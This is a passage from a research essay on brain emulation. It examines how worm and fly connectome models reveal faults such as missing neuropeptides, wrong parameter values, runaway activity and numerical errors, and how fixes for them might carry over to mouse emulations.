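The worms that supplied the recordings did have neuropeptides. When the optimisation program matched the model to their activity, it may have strengthened some synapses to imitate signals that neuropeptides carry by other routes. The model would then show the right neurons active together, but its predictions would be wrong if someone blocked a peptide or cut one of the exaggerated connections. Haspel and colleagues warn that fitted worm models in general may reproduce correlations without capturing their causes.

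Comparing the model with worms whose neurons have been stimulated could expose such a substitution. Zanichelli and colleagues describe no test of BAAIWorm that does this. Removing all the synapses shows that the model depends on them, but not that each one does what its counterpart does in the animal. Lifelike movement is also weak evidence, because with enough training, a model based on a worm's connectome can make a simulated fly's body walk realistically.

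Missing neuropeptides are one of the subtler faults that practice has to expose, because a worm model can crawl convincingly without them. A team that stopped once its worm looked right would probably have missed this fault. The worm evidence therefore supports a qualified form of premise 2, that small animals can reveal such faults if researchers test how the model responds to perturbations.

### Measuring every neuron

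Haspel and colleagues propose to run such tests on the whole nervous system. They want to measure every neuron's input-output function, the rule that gives its output for any combination of inputs and any internal state of the animal. They regard earlier stimulation experiments, including those by Randi's group, as only a start, because these measured only the average effect of one neuron on another.

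One plan is to breed worms in which each neuron has a 1-in-150 chance of responding to light. Most animals would then have between one and three such neurons, in random combinations, and the few with none would serve as controls. An automated system would move the worms under the microscope ten at a time. A single set-up could process about 50,000 animals a year, enough to cover all the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons.

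Haspel and colleagues calculate that the project needs about 900,000 seconds (250 hours) of recording, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. (They mistakenly convert this to 250 days.) The figure is very uncertain, and elsewhere they expect to need many thousands of hours. Randi and colleagues' recordings from normal worms total at most 75 hours. When Haspel and colleagues tested a made-up network of 100 neurons, longer recordings improved their predictions somewhat, while stimulating neurons during the recordings improved them greatly.

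They would count a simulation as successful if a group of perhaps 1,000 simulated worms, with the natural variation between individuals, reacted to any stimulation as a group of real worms would. The simulated worms should also move, feed, defecate, lay eggs and mate. They leave out learning because it takes longer than the recordings last, so a model could meet these criteria and still lack whatever allows a worm to learn from harm.

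A complete set of input-output functions would give a working worm model, but it would not show which molecules make each neuron behave as it does. Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, want to collect both kinds of information from the same animals, because the existing data on wiring, molecules and activity come from different worms and are hard to combine. Researchers would first stimulate and record a worm's neurons, then preserve the animal, expand its tissue so that a microscope can resolve the details, and map its wiring and molecules. To check the model, they would delete an ion channel in the software and compare the result with a worm that lacks the gene for that channel.

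Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, extend this into a general method for predicting a neuron's electrical properties from detailed images of its structure and molecules. They argue that wiring without molecular information is not enough, and suggest using the worm to test whether adding molecular information improves on predictions from the connectome alone. This would apply the add-and-retest step to a class of missing details. They also want researchers to agree on the tests in advance and to evaluate models on drugs and stimulations absent from their training data. In March 2026 they wrote that the paired data needed to train such a system did not yet exist.

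In October 2026, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi reported in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* that they had run OpenWorm's 302-neuron model on a single brain-inspired chip. Across the three versions they tested, the chip was between 514 and 1,211 times as fast as the conventional software. They judged accuracy by how closely the chip's output matched that of the conventional simulation, so any omission in that simulation would carry over undetected. For example, every neuron on the chip is a spiking neuron, unlike most of the worm's. Faster runs would help researchers test fixes, but they would also let a developer run a faulty model many more times.

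### Which omissions researchers have repaired

Researchers have filled most of the gaps in the wiring diagram. By 2011 they had a nearly complete map of the nervous system outside the throat, and in 2019 another group published corrected maps of both sexes that included the size of each synapse as a guide to its strength. Researchers have also added the missing feedback from the body, at least for the one kind of movement that BAAIWorm reproduces. Modellers could add both the wiring and the feedback because they already knew what was missing and how to represent it.

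Researchers have evidence that worm models omit neuropeptide signalling. They also have a mutant that isolates part of its effect and a list of matching receptors. They still need to know how much of each peptide a neuron releases, how far it spreads and how strongly it acts on the receiving cell. Zanichelli and colleagues list other gaps. Wiring maps often miss gap junctions, and researchers lack basic electrical measurements for many cells. As many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections may differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and nobody yet knows how much this matters for a simulation. Randi and colleagues also could not fully identify the causes of the mismatch that remained in the *unc-31* mutants.

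Knowing about a gap can prevent some suffering even before anyone repairs it. Natural opioids are neuropeptides, so a mouse emulation that omitted neuropeptides, as today's worm models do, would lack them. A developer who knew this could postpone painful experiments until the emulation included them. The worm results would not tell the developer how to build the missing system, and Randi and colleagues caution that peptides may spread more slowly, or less far, in a larger brain. Developers will have no fix to apply to the mouse until someone repairs the gap in a worm model and confirms the repair with new perturbations.

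## Calibration failures and crashes: what fly models have shown

Fly models have revealed more about wrong values than worm models, which have mostly shown what emulations leave out. A fly's brain has too many neurons to measure the electrical properties of each one, so two teams that published fly models in 2024 had to fill in the values another way. One team gave every neuron the same values, and the other let a training program choose them. Both models predicted a great deal correctly, but versions with quite different values did almost as well on the same tests, so passing the tests does not rule out a calibration failure.

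### A simple model of a spiking neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models of a cell that spikes. It ignores the cell's shape and tracks a single voltage, which leaks back towards a resting level between inputs. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of the whole fly brain from such neurons. The voltage $v_i$ of neuron $i$ and its input $g_i$ follow

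$$\tau_m \frac{dv_i}{dt} = -(v_i - v_{\text{rest}}) + g_i, \qquad \tau_g \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -g_i$$

The leak, $-(v_i - v_{\text{rest}})$, pulls the voltage back to rest with a time constant $\tau_m$ of 20 milliseconds. The input $g_i$ fades faster, with a time constant $\tau_g$ of 5 milliseconds. When another neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ changes by $W s_j N_{ij}$ after 1.8 milliseconds. $N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, $s_j$ is +1 if $j$ excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them, and $W$ is the strength of one synapse. When $v_i$ reaches 7 millivolts above rest, neuron $i$ fires, its voltage returns to rest, and it cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

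Shiu and colleagues set $W$ to 0.275 millivolts. With these values, one spike arriving through one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts at its peak, so a single spike would need about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025), which transferred the model to brain-inspired chips, reports that most connections have a strength of under 100 synapses. A neuron therefore usually fires only when several spikes reach it close together. Raising $W$ by 30% would strengthen every connection in the brain by the same proportion, and a single spike would then need only about 125 synapses.

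### One constant for the whole brain

Shiu and colleagues gave all 127,400 neurons in their model the same electrical properties, taken from earlier experiments and models. The synapse counts came from the FlyWire map, and software predicted from the microscope images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. The only remaining parameter was $W$, which they set, as Mineault puts it, by trial and error. They tuned it using MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, when the fly tastes sugar. At the value they chose, sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drove MN9 at roughly 80% of its maximum rate.

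They then used the model to predict which neurons respond to tastes, which make a fly extend its proboscis, and which it needs to do so. They checked these predictions by switching cell types on or off with light in living flies and watching the proboscis, or by recording the neurons' activity. Of the 164 predictions they could test, 91% agreed with the experiments.

Some of the successes would have been hard to guess from the wiring diagram. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The model also correctly predicted that a little-understood class of taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to attraction, would discourage feeding on weak sugar solutions but not stop it when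 the sugar was strong. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, whereas with the real strengths they did so every time.

The model's overall accuracy falls from 91% to 84% without one large set of tests, in which Shiu and colleagues stimulated 106 cell types. The model predicted that 11 of these would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would do nothing, but four had an effect. The model was therefore right about 95% of the cell types, but guessing "nothing" for all 106 would have been right for 87%. The model was also less good at identifying the neurons a behaviour depends on. Earlier experiments had found five cell types that flies need to start feeding on sugar, and the model identified three of them by the team's criterion.

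The most important results for the practice argument come from tests in which Shiu and colleagues deliberately changed the model's values. When they made $W$ 30% lower or higher, adjusting the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell only to 85% or 88%. When they changed the strength of inhibition relative to excitation by 50% in either direction, accuracy was still 88% or 89%. This is reassuring for neuroscientists, because the conclusions don't depend on a number nobody has measured. But it also means these tests are poor at detecting a calibration failure. A model with half the proper inhibition would pass nearly as many of them as the original, and weak inhibition in a mouse's pain pathways is one of the faults that seem likely to cause suffering.

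Some errors had larger effects. At the lower value of $W$, water-sensing neurons were much less able to activate MN9. Whether a connection excited or inhibited mattered more than how strong it was. Glutamate, a common transmitter, can excite or inhibit cells in the fly, and Shiu and colleagues assumed that it inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-alarm rate in the 106-cell-type test rose from 1% to 16%.

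### Fifty models with the same wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues used a training program to set their model's unknown values. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the visual system that detects motion. Many of these neurons never spike, so the model gave them smoothly varying voltages. The researchers fixed the connections, their synapse counts and their signs, which left 734 values to find: a resting voltage and a time constant for each cell type, and a synapse strength for each pair of connected types.

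The training used no recordings of neural activity. The program adjusted the values until the model, together with a small decoding network that read its output, could estimate the direction and speed of movement in clips from an animated film. Lappalainen and colleagues repeated this 50 times and compared the resulting models with the findings of 26 earlier studies. The models' typical response was correct for all 32 cell types known to prefer either light or dark flashes, and together the models correctly identified the fly's best-known motion detectors.

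Individual models differed, though. In a real fly, a cell type called T4c responds to upward movement. In some of the 50 models T4c preferred upward movement, in some it preferred downward movement, and in others it had no preference. The average errors of these three groups on the film clips were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. Models with a reversed T4c were therefore only 0.4% worse at the task they were trained for than models with a correct one, presumably because the decoding network had learned to read the reversed signal. Anyone who judged these models by performance alone could easily have accepted a wrong one.

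The error was fairly easy to fix. In models where T4c's preferred direction was reversed, two of the cell types that feed into it also had reversed responses. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the models in which T4c had the direction measured in real flies, those two cell types also responded correctly.

The visual models also suggest a limit to Shiu and colleagues' method. With random, untrained values, a model could still distinguish cells that prefer light from cells that prefer dark, but it predicted motion preferences poorly. The predictions were about as poor when Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model but gave all excitatory cell types one shared set of values and all inhibitory types another. Detecting motion requires comparing signals that arrive at different times, so differences between cells matter. Identical neurons may be good enough for feeding and grooming but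 wrong for vision, so a team that has checked one circuit can't assume the same values will work for the rest of the brain.

In their 2025 paper *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar used one simulated network as a "teacher", standing in for a real brain, and trained a "student" with the same wiring but unknown cell properties to reproduce its activity. Even with the complete wiring, the student's activity often remained undetermined, but recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* likewise summarises the theory as showing that a fixed wiring diagram permits many patterns of activity and that a few recordings can identify the right one.

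This is good news for emulation, because nobody expects to record every neuron in a mouse. But it depends on having the wiring. In simulations, a network trained without the wiring on recordings from part of a circuit could match each recorded neuron and still work by a different mechanism. Wiring also predicts activity better in some circuits than in others. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that classified handwritten digits. A model that had the connections but not their strengths reproduced the original activity with a correlation of 0.85 when neurons connected to 10% of their possible partners, but only 0.38 when they connected to 80%. When the model also had estimates of the strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 across that range.

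### How a good fit can hide wrong values

Suppose that a neuron's output is $w_1 a + w_2 b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activities of two other neurons, and that developers have to find $w_1$ and $w_2$ from recordings. If $a$, $b$ and the output are equal in every recording, any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits perfectly, including (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (5, −4). If something then raises $a$ to 1 and leaves $b$ at 0, models with these three pairs of weights give outputs of 0.9, 0.1 and 5.

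Recording the animal for longer under the same conditions would not help, but one experiment that activated $a$ on its own would. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise conclude that passive recordings of real brains often leave a model's values undetermined.

Biological circuits have this problem too. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Versions with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. Because these were simulations, the result does not by itself show that healthy animals differ this much. If they do, there is no single correct set of values, and developers would need the values of the particular animal they are copying. Shiu and colleagues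 mention research on the same circuit as evidence that wiring narrows down how a circuit works but does not fully determine it.

A calibration failure of this kind could stay hidden until the simulated animal is hurt or frightened. Developers might fit a mouse model to recordings of an animal resting and exploring a familiar cage, then test it successfully against more recordings of the same sort. An injury or the smell of a predator would activate combinations of neurons that never occurred in the recordings, and values that had made no difference during calm behaviour would start to affect the model's activity. The copy might feel almost nothing, or far more pain or fear than a living mouse would.

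None of the fly work described here has tested whether models fail under threat or injury. Shiu and colleagues' model does not represent internal states, so it responds to sugar the same way whether the fly would have been hungry, full or alarmed. The reasons to expect such failures are the algebra and cases like T4c, in which models that did equally well on one task differed on something else. To test this directly, researchers would have to record flies while frightening or injuring them, so practising on flies could itself harm their welfare.

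### How wrong values become runaway activity

A small error in a value can have a large effect when neurons excite each other in loops. The simplest example is a network whose activity $r$ changes in steps according to

$$r(t+1) = g\, r(t) + 1$$

The 1 is a constant external input, and each unit of activity causes $g$ units of activity at the next step. If $g$ is below 1, the activity settles at $1/(1-g)$. This is 20 for $g = 0.95$ and 100 for $g = 0.99$, so raising $g$ by about 4% makes the network five times as active. If $g$ rises another 2%, to 1.01, the activity grows without limit. Starting from zero, it passes 170 after 100 steps and two million after 1,000.

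After 10 steps, the network with $g = 0.99$ has reached 9.6 and the one with $g = 1.01$ has reached 10.5, so a developer who stopped the test there could easily mistake the second network for a stable one.

Spiking neurons can't increase their activity without limit, because each has to recover after it fires. Runaway activity in a network of them looks more like a seizure, with large numbers of cells firing very fast. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019) documented this in an early fly model, described in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*. No complete wiring map existed yet, so they assembled 20,089 neurons from images of many female flies and inferred the connections from how close the cells' branches came to each other.

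With excitation and inhibition weighted equally, the average firing rate across the whole network rose to nearly 100 spikes per second within one second. Strengthening inhibition, at ratios of up to 100 to 1, reduced the firing rate and delayed the seizure-like activity, but did not prevent it or stop it once it had started.

Real synapses weaken briefly when used heavily, because they run low on transmitter. Huang and colleagues made the model more stable by adding this short-term depression to every synapse, with inhibition set to 10 times the strength of excitation. When the synapses recovered slowly enough, seizure-like activity took up half or less of a 10-second run, and episodes usually ended within a few seconds. The same change did not stabilise a network with randomly rearranged connections, so the fly's wiring contributed to the result.

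A fidelity error seems to have caused this crash, since retuning failed and adding a missing part worked. This is not certain, because Huang and colleagues retuned only one overall ratio. There may also have been a calibration failure. Their model treated about 6,000 glutamate neurons, or 30% of the total, as excitatory. If most of them are inhibitory, as Shiu and colleagues assume, the model turned a large amount of the brain's inhibition into excitation, which would make runaway activity much more likely. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that glutamate can inhibit cells in the fly.

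A repair that stops the seizures can therefore leave other faults in place. The model runs for longer and looks more like a working brain, but it may still have the wrong sign on thousands of neurons. Preventing crashes in advance could have a similar effect. Lappalainen and colleagues added a training step that pushed each cell type's average activity towards a target level, to stop neurons from falling silent or becoming explosively active. It penalised too little activity 100 times as heavily as too much. This is a sensible way to get a usable model, but it suppresses the symptoms of wrong values without necessarily correcting them.

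### Silence and numerical faults

Activity dies out if synapses are too weak or thresholds too high. Shiu and colleagues assumed in their model that no neuron fires unless something stimulates it. Even when sugar-sensing neurons fired 200 times a second, the highest rate tested, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons responded. The model predicted the feeding circuit well even though more than 99% of its neurons were inactive.

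The model's neurons are silent unless stimulated. The developers chose this, so it isn't a crash, but it hides faults. Inhibiting a neuron that is already silent changes nothing, so the model cannot reproduce circuits that work by releasing a neuron from inhibition. This probably explains one of its wrong predictions. In living flies, activating a cell type called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, but in the model it has no effect. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, which frees the cells that drive the motor neuron MN9. They expect the model to do badly wherever a circuit depends on constant background inhibition.

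A brain model that is almost entirely silent seems unlikely to feel anything. Adding realistic background activity would improve the model, but any runaway feedback loop could then amplify that activity. Even very little activity may be enough to start a seizure. In Huang and colleagues' model, neurons without input from other neurons fired only about once every four minutes, yet the connected network still ended in seizures.

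Other crashes come from the arithmetic. A computer calculates a neuron's voltage in steps of length $\Delta t$. If $v$ is the distance from rest and the neuron receives no input, the simplest method gives

$$v(t + \Delta t) = \left(1 - \frac{\Delta t}{\tau_m}\right) v(t)$$

With $\tau_m$ at 20 milliseconds and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the method multiplies the voltage by 0.995 each time, and it falls smoothly towards rest. With steps of 50 milliseconds, the multiplier is −1.5, so the voltage swings from one side of rest to the other and grows by half at every step, even though the equation describes a neuron settling to rest. Wang and colleagues used the 0.1-millisecond step when they rebuilt Shiu's model. Lappalainen and colleagues used longer steps but kept every cell's time constant at least as long as a step, which keeps the multiplier from going negative.

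Huang and colleagues found a stranger numerical fault, in which inhibition made neurons fire. An inhibitory synapse in their model pulls a neuron's voltage towards −70 millivolts. Some neurons received so much inhibition at once that their voltage went far below that level. The next inhibitory signal pulled it back up, and a strong enough signal sent it past the firing threshold. They fixed this by limiting how far the voltage could move in one step. If the fault affected only a few cells, the simulation would keep running with no apparent crash. In an emulated mouse, those cells might be ones that should be quiet when the animal is safe.

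Moving a model to new hardware can also introduce such errors. To fit Shiu's model onto their chips, Wang and colleagues had to round numbers and cap the strongest connections. They checked the effects by repeating an experiment with the sugar-sensing neurons and comparing firing rates with those in the original simulation. This is a good test of the few hundred neurons that respond to sugar, but it would not reveal an error in the rest of the brain.

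### When the body covers for the brain

The models so far have no body, or only a motor neuron whose firing stands for a movement. In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Andregg (2026) announced it for the company in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* and credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". The same share of Shiu and colleagues' predictions held, but most of those were about individual cell types in a model without a body, and they do not measure how closely a virtual fly behaves like a real one.

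Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a technical description of the system, which combines Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Events in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model calculates a response. The software then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body and converts it into simple instructions to turn, walk faster, groom or feed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, translate these instructions into joint movements. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its senses update, and the loop starts again.

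Eon's team acknowledges several weaknesses. Fifteen milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. The team set by hand how strongly each sensation activates the brain and how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The system uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a real fly's brain. The visual input is "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects what the simulated fly does. An approaching object activates escape neurons in the brain model, but the team has not yet connected them to an escape movement. If a copy like this could feel fear, it might detect a predator and be unable to flee.

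Critics have focused on the controllers. Srinivas Turaga, who helped create the visual model, told The Transmitter in *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail to show that its model did better. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the makers of the simulated body had already published a video of very similar behaviour without using a connectome. The worm connectome that learned to walk a fly's body in *The digital sphinx* is experimental evidence for the same point, and one of the study's reviewers read the study as a rebuttal of Eon. Philip Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon, partly agrees with the critics and told The Transmitter that the fly is not a full copy.

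Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes research on brain emulation, concludes that a body with built-in controllers for balancing, walking and grooming smooths out wrong or chaotic signals from the brain, so almost any input can end up looking like behaviour. If the brain model in such a system had the kind of seizure that Huang and colleagues saw, the command neurons might all fire at once, and the controllers might turn this into brisk walking in circles. Someone watching the video could think that the fly was exploring.

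Developers who practise on an embodied fly therefore need to monitor the brain's activity directly and repeat each demonstration with a random network in place of the connectome. If the fly behaves just as well with the random network, its behaviour is not evidence that the brain model works. The newer male connectome includes the nerve cord, so developers may be able to replace some of the trained controllers with mapped neurons, which would make faults in the brain model more likely to show in the fly's behaviour.

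### Observed and expected failures

Researchers have observed runaway activity in a fly model, and they have found and corrected a numerical fault that made inhibition excite cells. They have also trained models with the fly's wiring but the wrong values, in which cells respond to movement in the wrong direction. Other failures are still predictions. Eon describes the limits of its loop but does not report a run in which the loop broke down and disturbed the brain. There is also good reason to expect that a model could behave normally in calm conditions and then go wrong under threat or injury, but researchers have not observed it.

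Premise 2 is therefore strongest for crashes. They come from feedback loops and time steps, which any brain emulation will have (models of mammalian cortex can become unstable too). They are usually easy to notice if someone is looking at the neurons. But a model that collapses at once is among the least likely to suffer. Calibration failures matter more for welfare in models that work well enough to pass. Work on flies can reveal these failures too, as it did with T4c, but only if researchers measure the right cells or test the model in conditions that its developers did not use to fit it.

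## Which fixes carry over from worms and flies to mammals

Premise 3 of the practice argument is that fixes developed in worms and flies also help in a mouse. How well a fix carries over depends mostly on how specific it is to fly biology. Better tracing software depends on almost no fly biology, a rule for deciding whether a synapse excites or inhibits depends on some, and the measured strength of a fly's synapse is almost entirely specific to the fly.

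### Tools and test procedures

Work on small animals has greatly improved the software that traces neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that in 2018, people took an average of 11.2 hours to reconstruct each of 120 neurons in a fly's brain. The FlyWire project later cut this to 19 minutes because software did more of the tracing. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

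The methods also work on mice, but they don't yet save enough labour to make checking a whole brain practical. At 19 minutes per neuron, checking all 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain would take about 11,000 years of full-time work, and mouse neurons are bigger and more complicated than a fly's. Researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing about 120,000 neurons, but by January 2025 people had corrected just over 1,700 of the axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output. Newer AI methods have cut the most important errors at least tenfold, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that a complete reconstruction on this scale is now affordable.

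A tracing mistake that nobody catches becomes a fidelity error in the emulation. But developers can often find such mistakes by rechecking the images, and they can practise on mouse tissue directly. E11 Bio, a research organisation, gave neurons in a mouse's hippocampus distinctive combinations of 18 proteins so that software could recognise pieces of the same cell. This made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. Tracing software therefore carries over well but gives the practice argument little support, since developers can improve it without running an emulated fly.

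Simulation programs are a better case, because many of their faults appear only when they run. The mouse model in *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* runs on NEURON, which can also run OpenWorm's models. Correcting an error in NEURON's arithmetic would therefore help with both the worm and the mouse.

Larger brains need larger computers, which can introduce new faults. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 linked computers in Shenzhen. They had to prevent race conditions, in which two parts of a program update the same neuron at once and one update can overwrite the other. A fly model on a single graphics card could also have this fault, but it would not test whether spikes reach the right computer, among thousands, at the right time. Spikes in Feng's network arrive after 1 to 354 time steps,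 whereas every spike in Shiu's fly model has the same delay.

CerebroSim also saves memory by recalculating synapses as needed instead of storing them. It can do this because a program generated the connections, guided by MRI scans that show bundles of fibres but not synapses. An emulation would have to store the scanned individual's actual synapses, so even a successful CerebroSim run at human scale leaves that part of the engineering untested.

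Test procedures carry over best. In 2020, the Allen Institute for Brain Science published a model of mouse visual cortex. Its developers checked features such as the neurons' firing rates and preferred directions of movement. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a later study compared the model with a different measurement, the flow of current at different depths in the cortex, and found that it did not match. The fit improved when the researchers changed the connection strengths and added feedback from elsewhere in the brain. Worm researchers also test models in new ways and add what is missing. But the missing part here was specific to the mouse's visual system, and only mouse data could reveal it.

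### Rules and values

Fly modellers decide whether a neuron excites or inhibits others by identifying its transmitter and then looking up what that transmitter does.

The two-step method should work in a mouse, but the fly's list of transmitters would not. Glutamate, which Shiu and colleagues treated as inhibitory, is the main excitatory transmitter in mammals, and most neurons in the cortex release it. Reusing the fly's list would turn most of the cortex's excitation into inhibition. Developers are unlikely to make this mistake, because glutamate's role in mammals is well known. Undiscovered differences are more dangerous, because a developer could reuse a rule that had worked in flies without any reason to doubt it.

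Neuropeptides are a likely source of such differences. Biologists have found about 160 genes for neuropeptide precursors in the worm, about 50 in the fly and 40 to 45 in the mouse. A model of the mouse brain needs to include neuropeptides, as a model of the worm's does, but most of the worm's list of which peptide activates which receptor does not carry over to the mouse.

The plan depends most on a rule that would predict a neuron's activity from its structure and chemistry. Researchers hope to learn this rule in small animals, but it may not hold in mammals. For example, a synapse of a given size could be stronger in a mouse than in a fly. Researchers can check the rule before they emulate a whole mouse brain, because the team that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex first recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons in the living animal. Those neurons were all in the visual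 cortex, however, so a rule that held there could still fail in the parts of the brain that produce pain or fear.

Values measured in flies are of almost no use in a mouse model, though modellers borrow values between closely related animals. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate pieces of rat cortex, used mouse data where rat data were missing and adult data for young animals. It also applied measurements from two regions of the cortex to a larger area. This is a reasonable way to start, but any borrowed value could cause a calibration failure.

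### Faults that only a mammal can show

Even genetically identical worms differ in their wiring, but more depends on such differences in mammals. Mineault notes that flies have very similar brains and that wiring drives what those brains do, whereas learning drives much of what the mammalian cortex does. Developers can therefore check one fly's map against another's, and an average of several flies may still work, but an average of several mice would probably lose what each mouse had learned. Zanichelli and colleagues report that genetically identical mice show stable differences in anxiety even in standardised conditions. Settings that give one mouse's copy a normal level of anxiety could therefore leave another's constantly afraid.

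Learning also makes a model harder to balance. *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity* reports that a rat cortex model became more active overall when its excitatory synapses could change with experience. Its developers had to reduce the background input to bring firing rates back to normal. Flies learn too, so developers could discover this problem in a fly emulation first. They could not have discovered it in Shiu's or Lappalainen's fly models, which do not learn while they run.

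Fixes for sleep also carry over only in part. Worms and flies both have sleep-like states, and a fly emulation could show that a copy needs some way of switching between sleep and waking. But flies have no cortex or thalamus, the structure that relays most sensory signals to the cortex. In mammals, the thalamus and cortex together produce spindles, short bursts of rhythmic activity during sleep. The rodent model in *Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles* can represent both wakefulness and sleep. To put it into a waking state, its developers started from published firing rates for its inputs and tried combinations until every type of cell fired in a plausible, uncorrelated way. They needed mammalian recordings to judge what was plausible.

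Other rhythms move across the cortex as waves. *Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex* cites recordings of such waves at many frequencies, and a long-standing conjecture that they help to control changes in synapses. An emulated mouse might have normal firing rates but waves that travel in the wrong direction or at the wrong speed, and developers could not learn from a fly whether this mattered.

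Large neurons in the mammalian cortex have long branches that can produce their own electrical spikes, so the effect of an input depends on where it arrives. A model with a single voltage per neuron, like Shiu's, cannot reproduce this. Developers could use flies to practise simulating branched cells, but they would have to measure how the branches behave in mammals.

The biggest difficulty is that researchers can record so few of a mouse's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast recording a brain's activity with mapping its structure, for which a lab can preserve a dead brain and image it for as long as necessary. In a living brain, microscopes can follow individual cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes reach deeper but sample few neurons. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of 11 labs, inserted probes 547 times into 115 mice and covered 267 brain areas,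 but a set of probes can record at most a few thousand neurons at a time.

Many of the structures most involved in pain and fear, including the amygdala, the hypothalamus and parts of the brainstem, lie deep in the brain. Developers may eventually have a complete wiring map of these areas but be able to record activity from only a small fraction of their neurons. As mapping gets further ahead of recording, a larger share of any mouse emulation will depend on rules from small animals. This makes Premise 3 more important to the practice argument and harder to test.

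Mammal-only faults may also take longer to find, so practice may prevent only a small share of faulty runs even if most faults are shared. Suppose a mouse project would meet 100 faults, and practice on flies removes the 60 that also occur in flies. If every fault would have taken 50 faulty runs to find and fix, practice prevents 60% of the faulty runs. If the mammal-only faults take 500 runs each, because developers cannot record the neurons involved, practice prevents only 3,000 of 23,000, or 13%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

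### What models of mammalian cortex have shown

Detailed models of the mammalian cortex have already gone wrong in ways that show what to expect from an emulation. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described the Blue Brain Project's model of a block of cortex from a two-week-old rat, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in 0.29 cubic millimetres. The team had no wiring map to copy, so they recorded more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain, reconstructed the shapes of 1,009 of them and filled the block with variations on these shapes. They then placed synapses where the cells' branches overlapped, up to realistic densities.

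The model's behaviour depended heavily on the amount of calcium in the fluid around the cells, which affects how likely a synapse is to release transmitter when a spike arrives. At 2.0 millimolar, which represents a brain slice in a dish, a small stimulus set off a wave of activity that spread through the tissue because inhibition could not act fast enough to contain it. At 1.25 millimolar, which represents a living brain, the response stayed local and the neurons fired more independently.

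*Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) shows how large the effect can be. At a synapse between two large neurons in a deep layer of the cortex, a spike has about a 50% chance of releasing transmitter in a brain slice, but only about a 10% chance in a living animal. A modeller who used the slice value would make these synapses about five times too strong on average, at least for the first spike in a series.

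Calcium also changes the balance between excitation and inhibition. *Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE* describes a version of the model in different software. Its developers assumed that lower calcium greatly weakens connections between excitatory neurons but has less effect on those between excitatory neurons and certain inhibitory cells. When they lowered calcium from 2.0 to 1.2 millimolar, this network also moved from synchronised to unsynchronised activity. A programming error in the original is therefore unlikely to explain the shift, but the result is not independent evidence about real brains, because both versions rest on much of the same biology.

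Markram and colleagues also built five versions of the model, each from one rat's data. The calcium level at which activity became synchronised, the model's tipping point, ranged from 1.23 to 1.31 millimolar, a spread of about 6%. At 1.25 millimolar, the most excitable model would be synchronised and the least excitable would not. When the team set each model's calcium relative to its own tipping point, the differences between the models became much smaller. A setting that kept one emulated mouse stable could therefore push another into runaway activity, even if the developers had made no mistake with the first.

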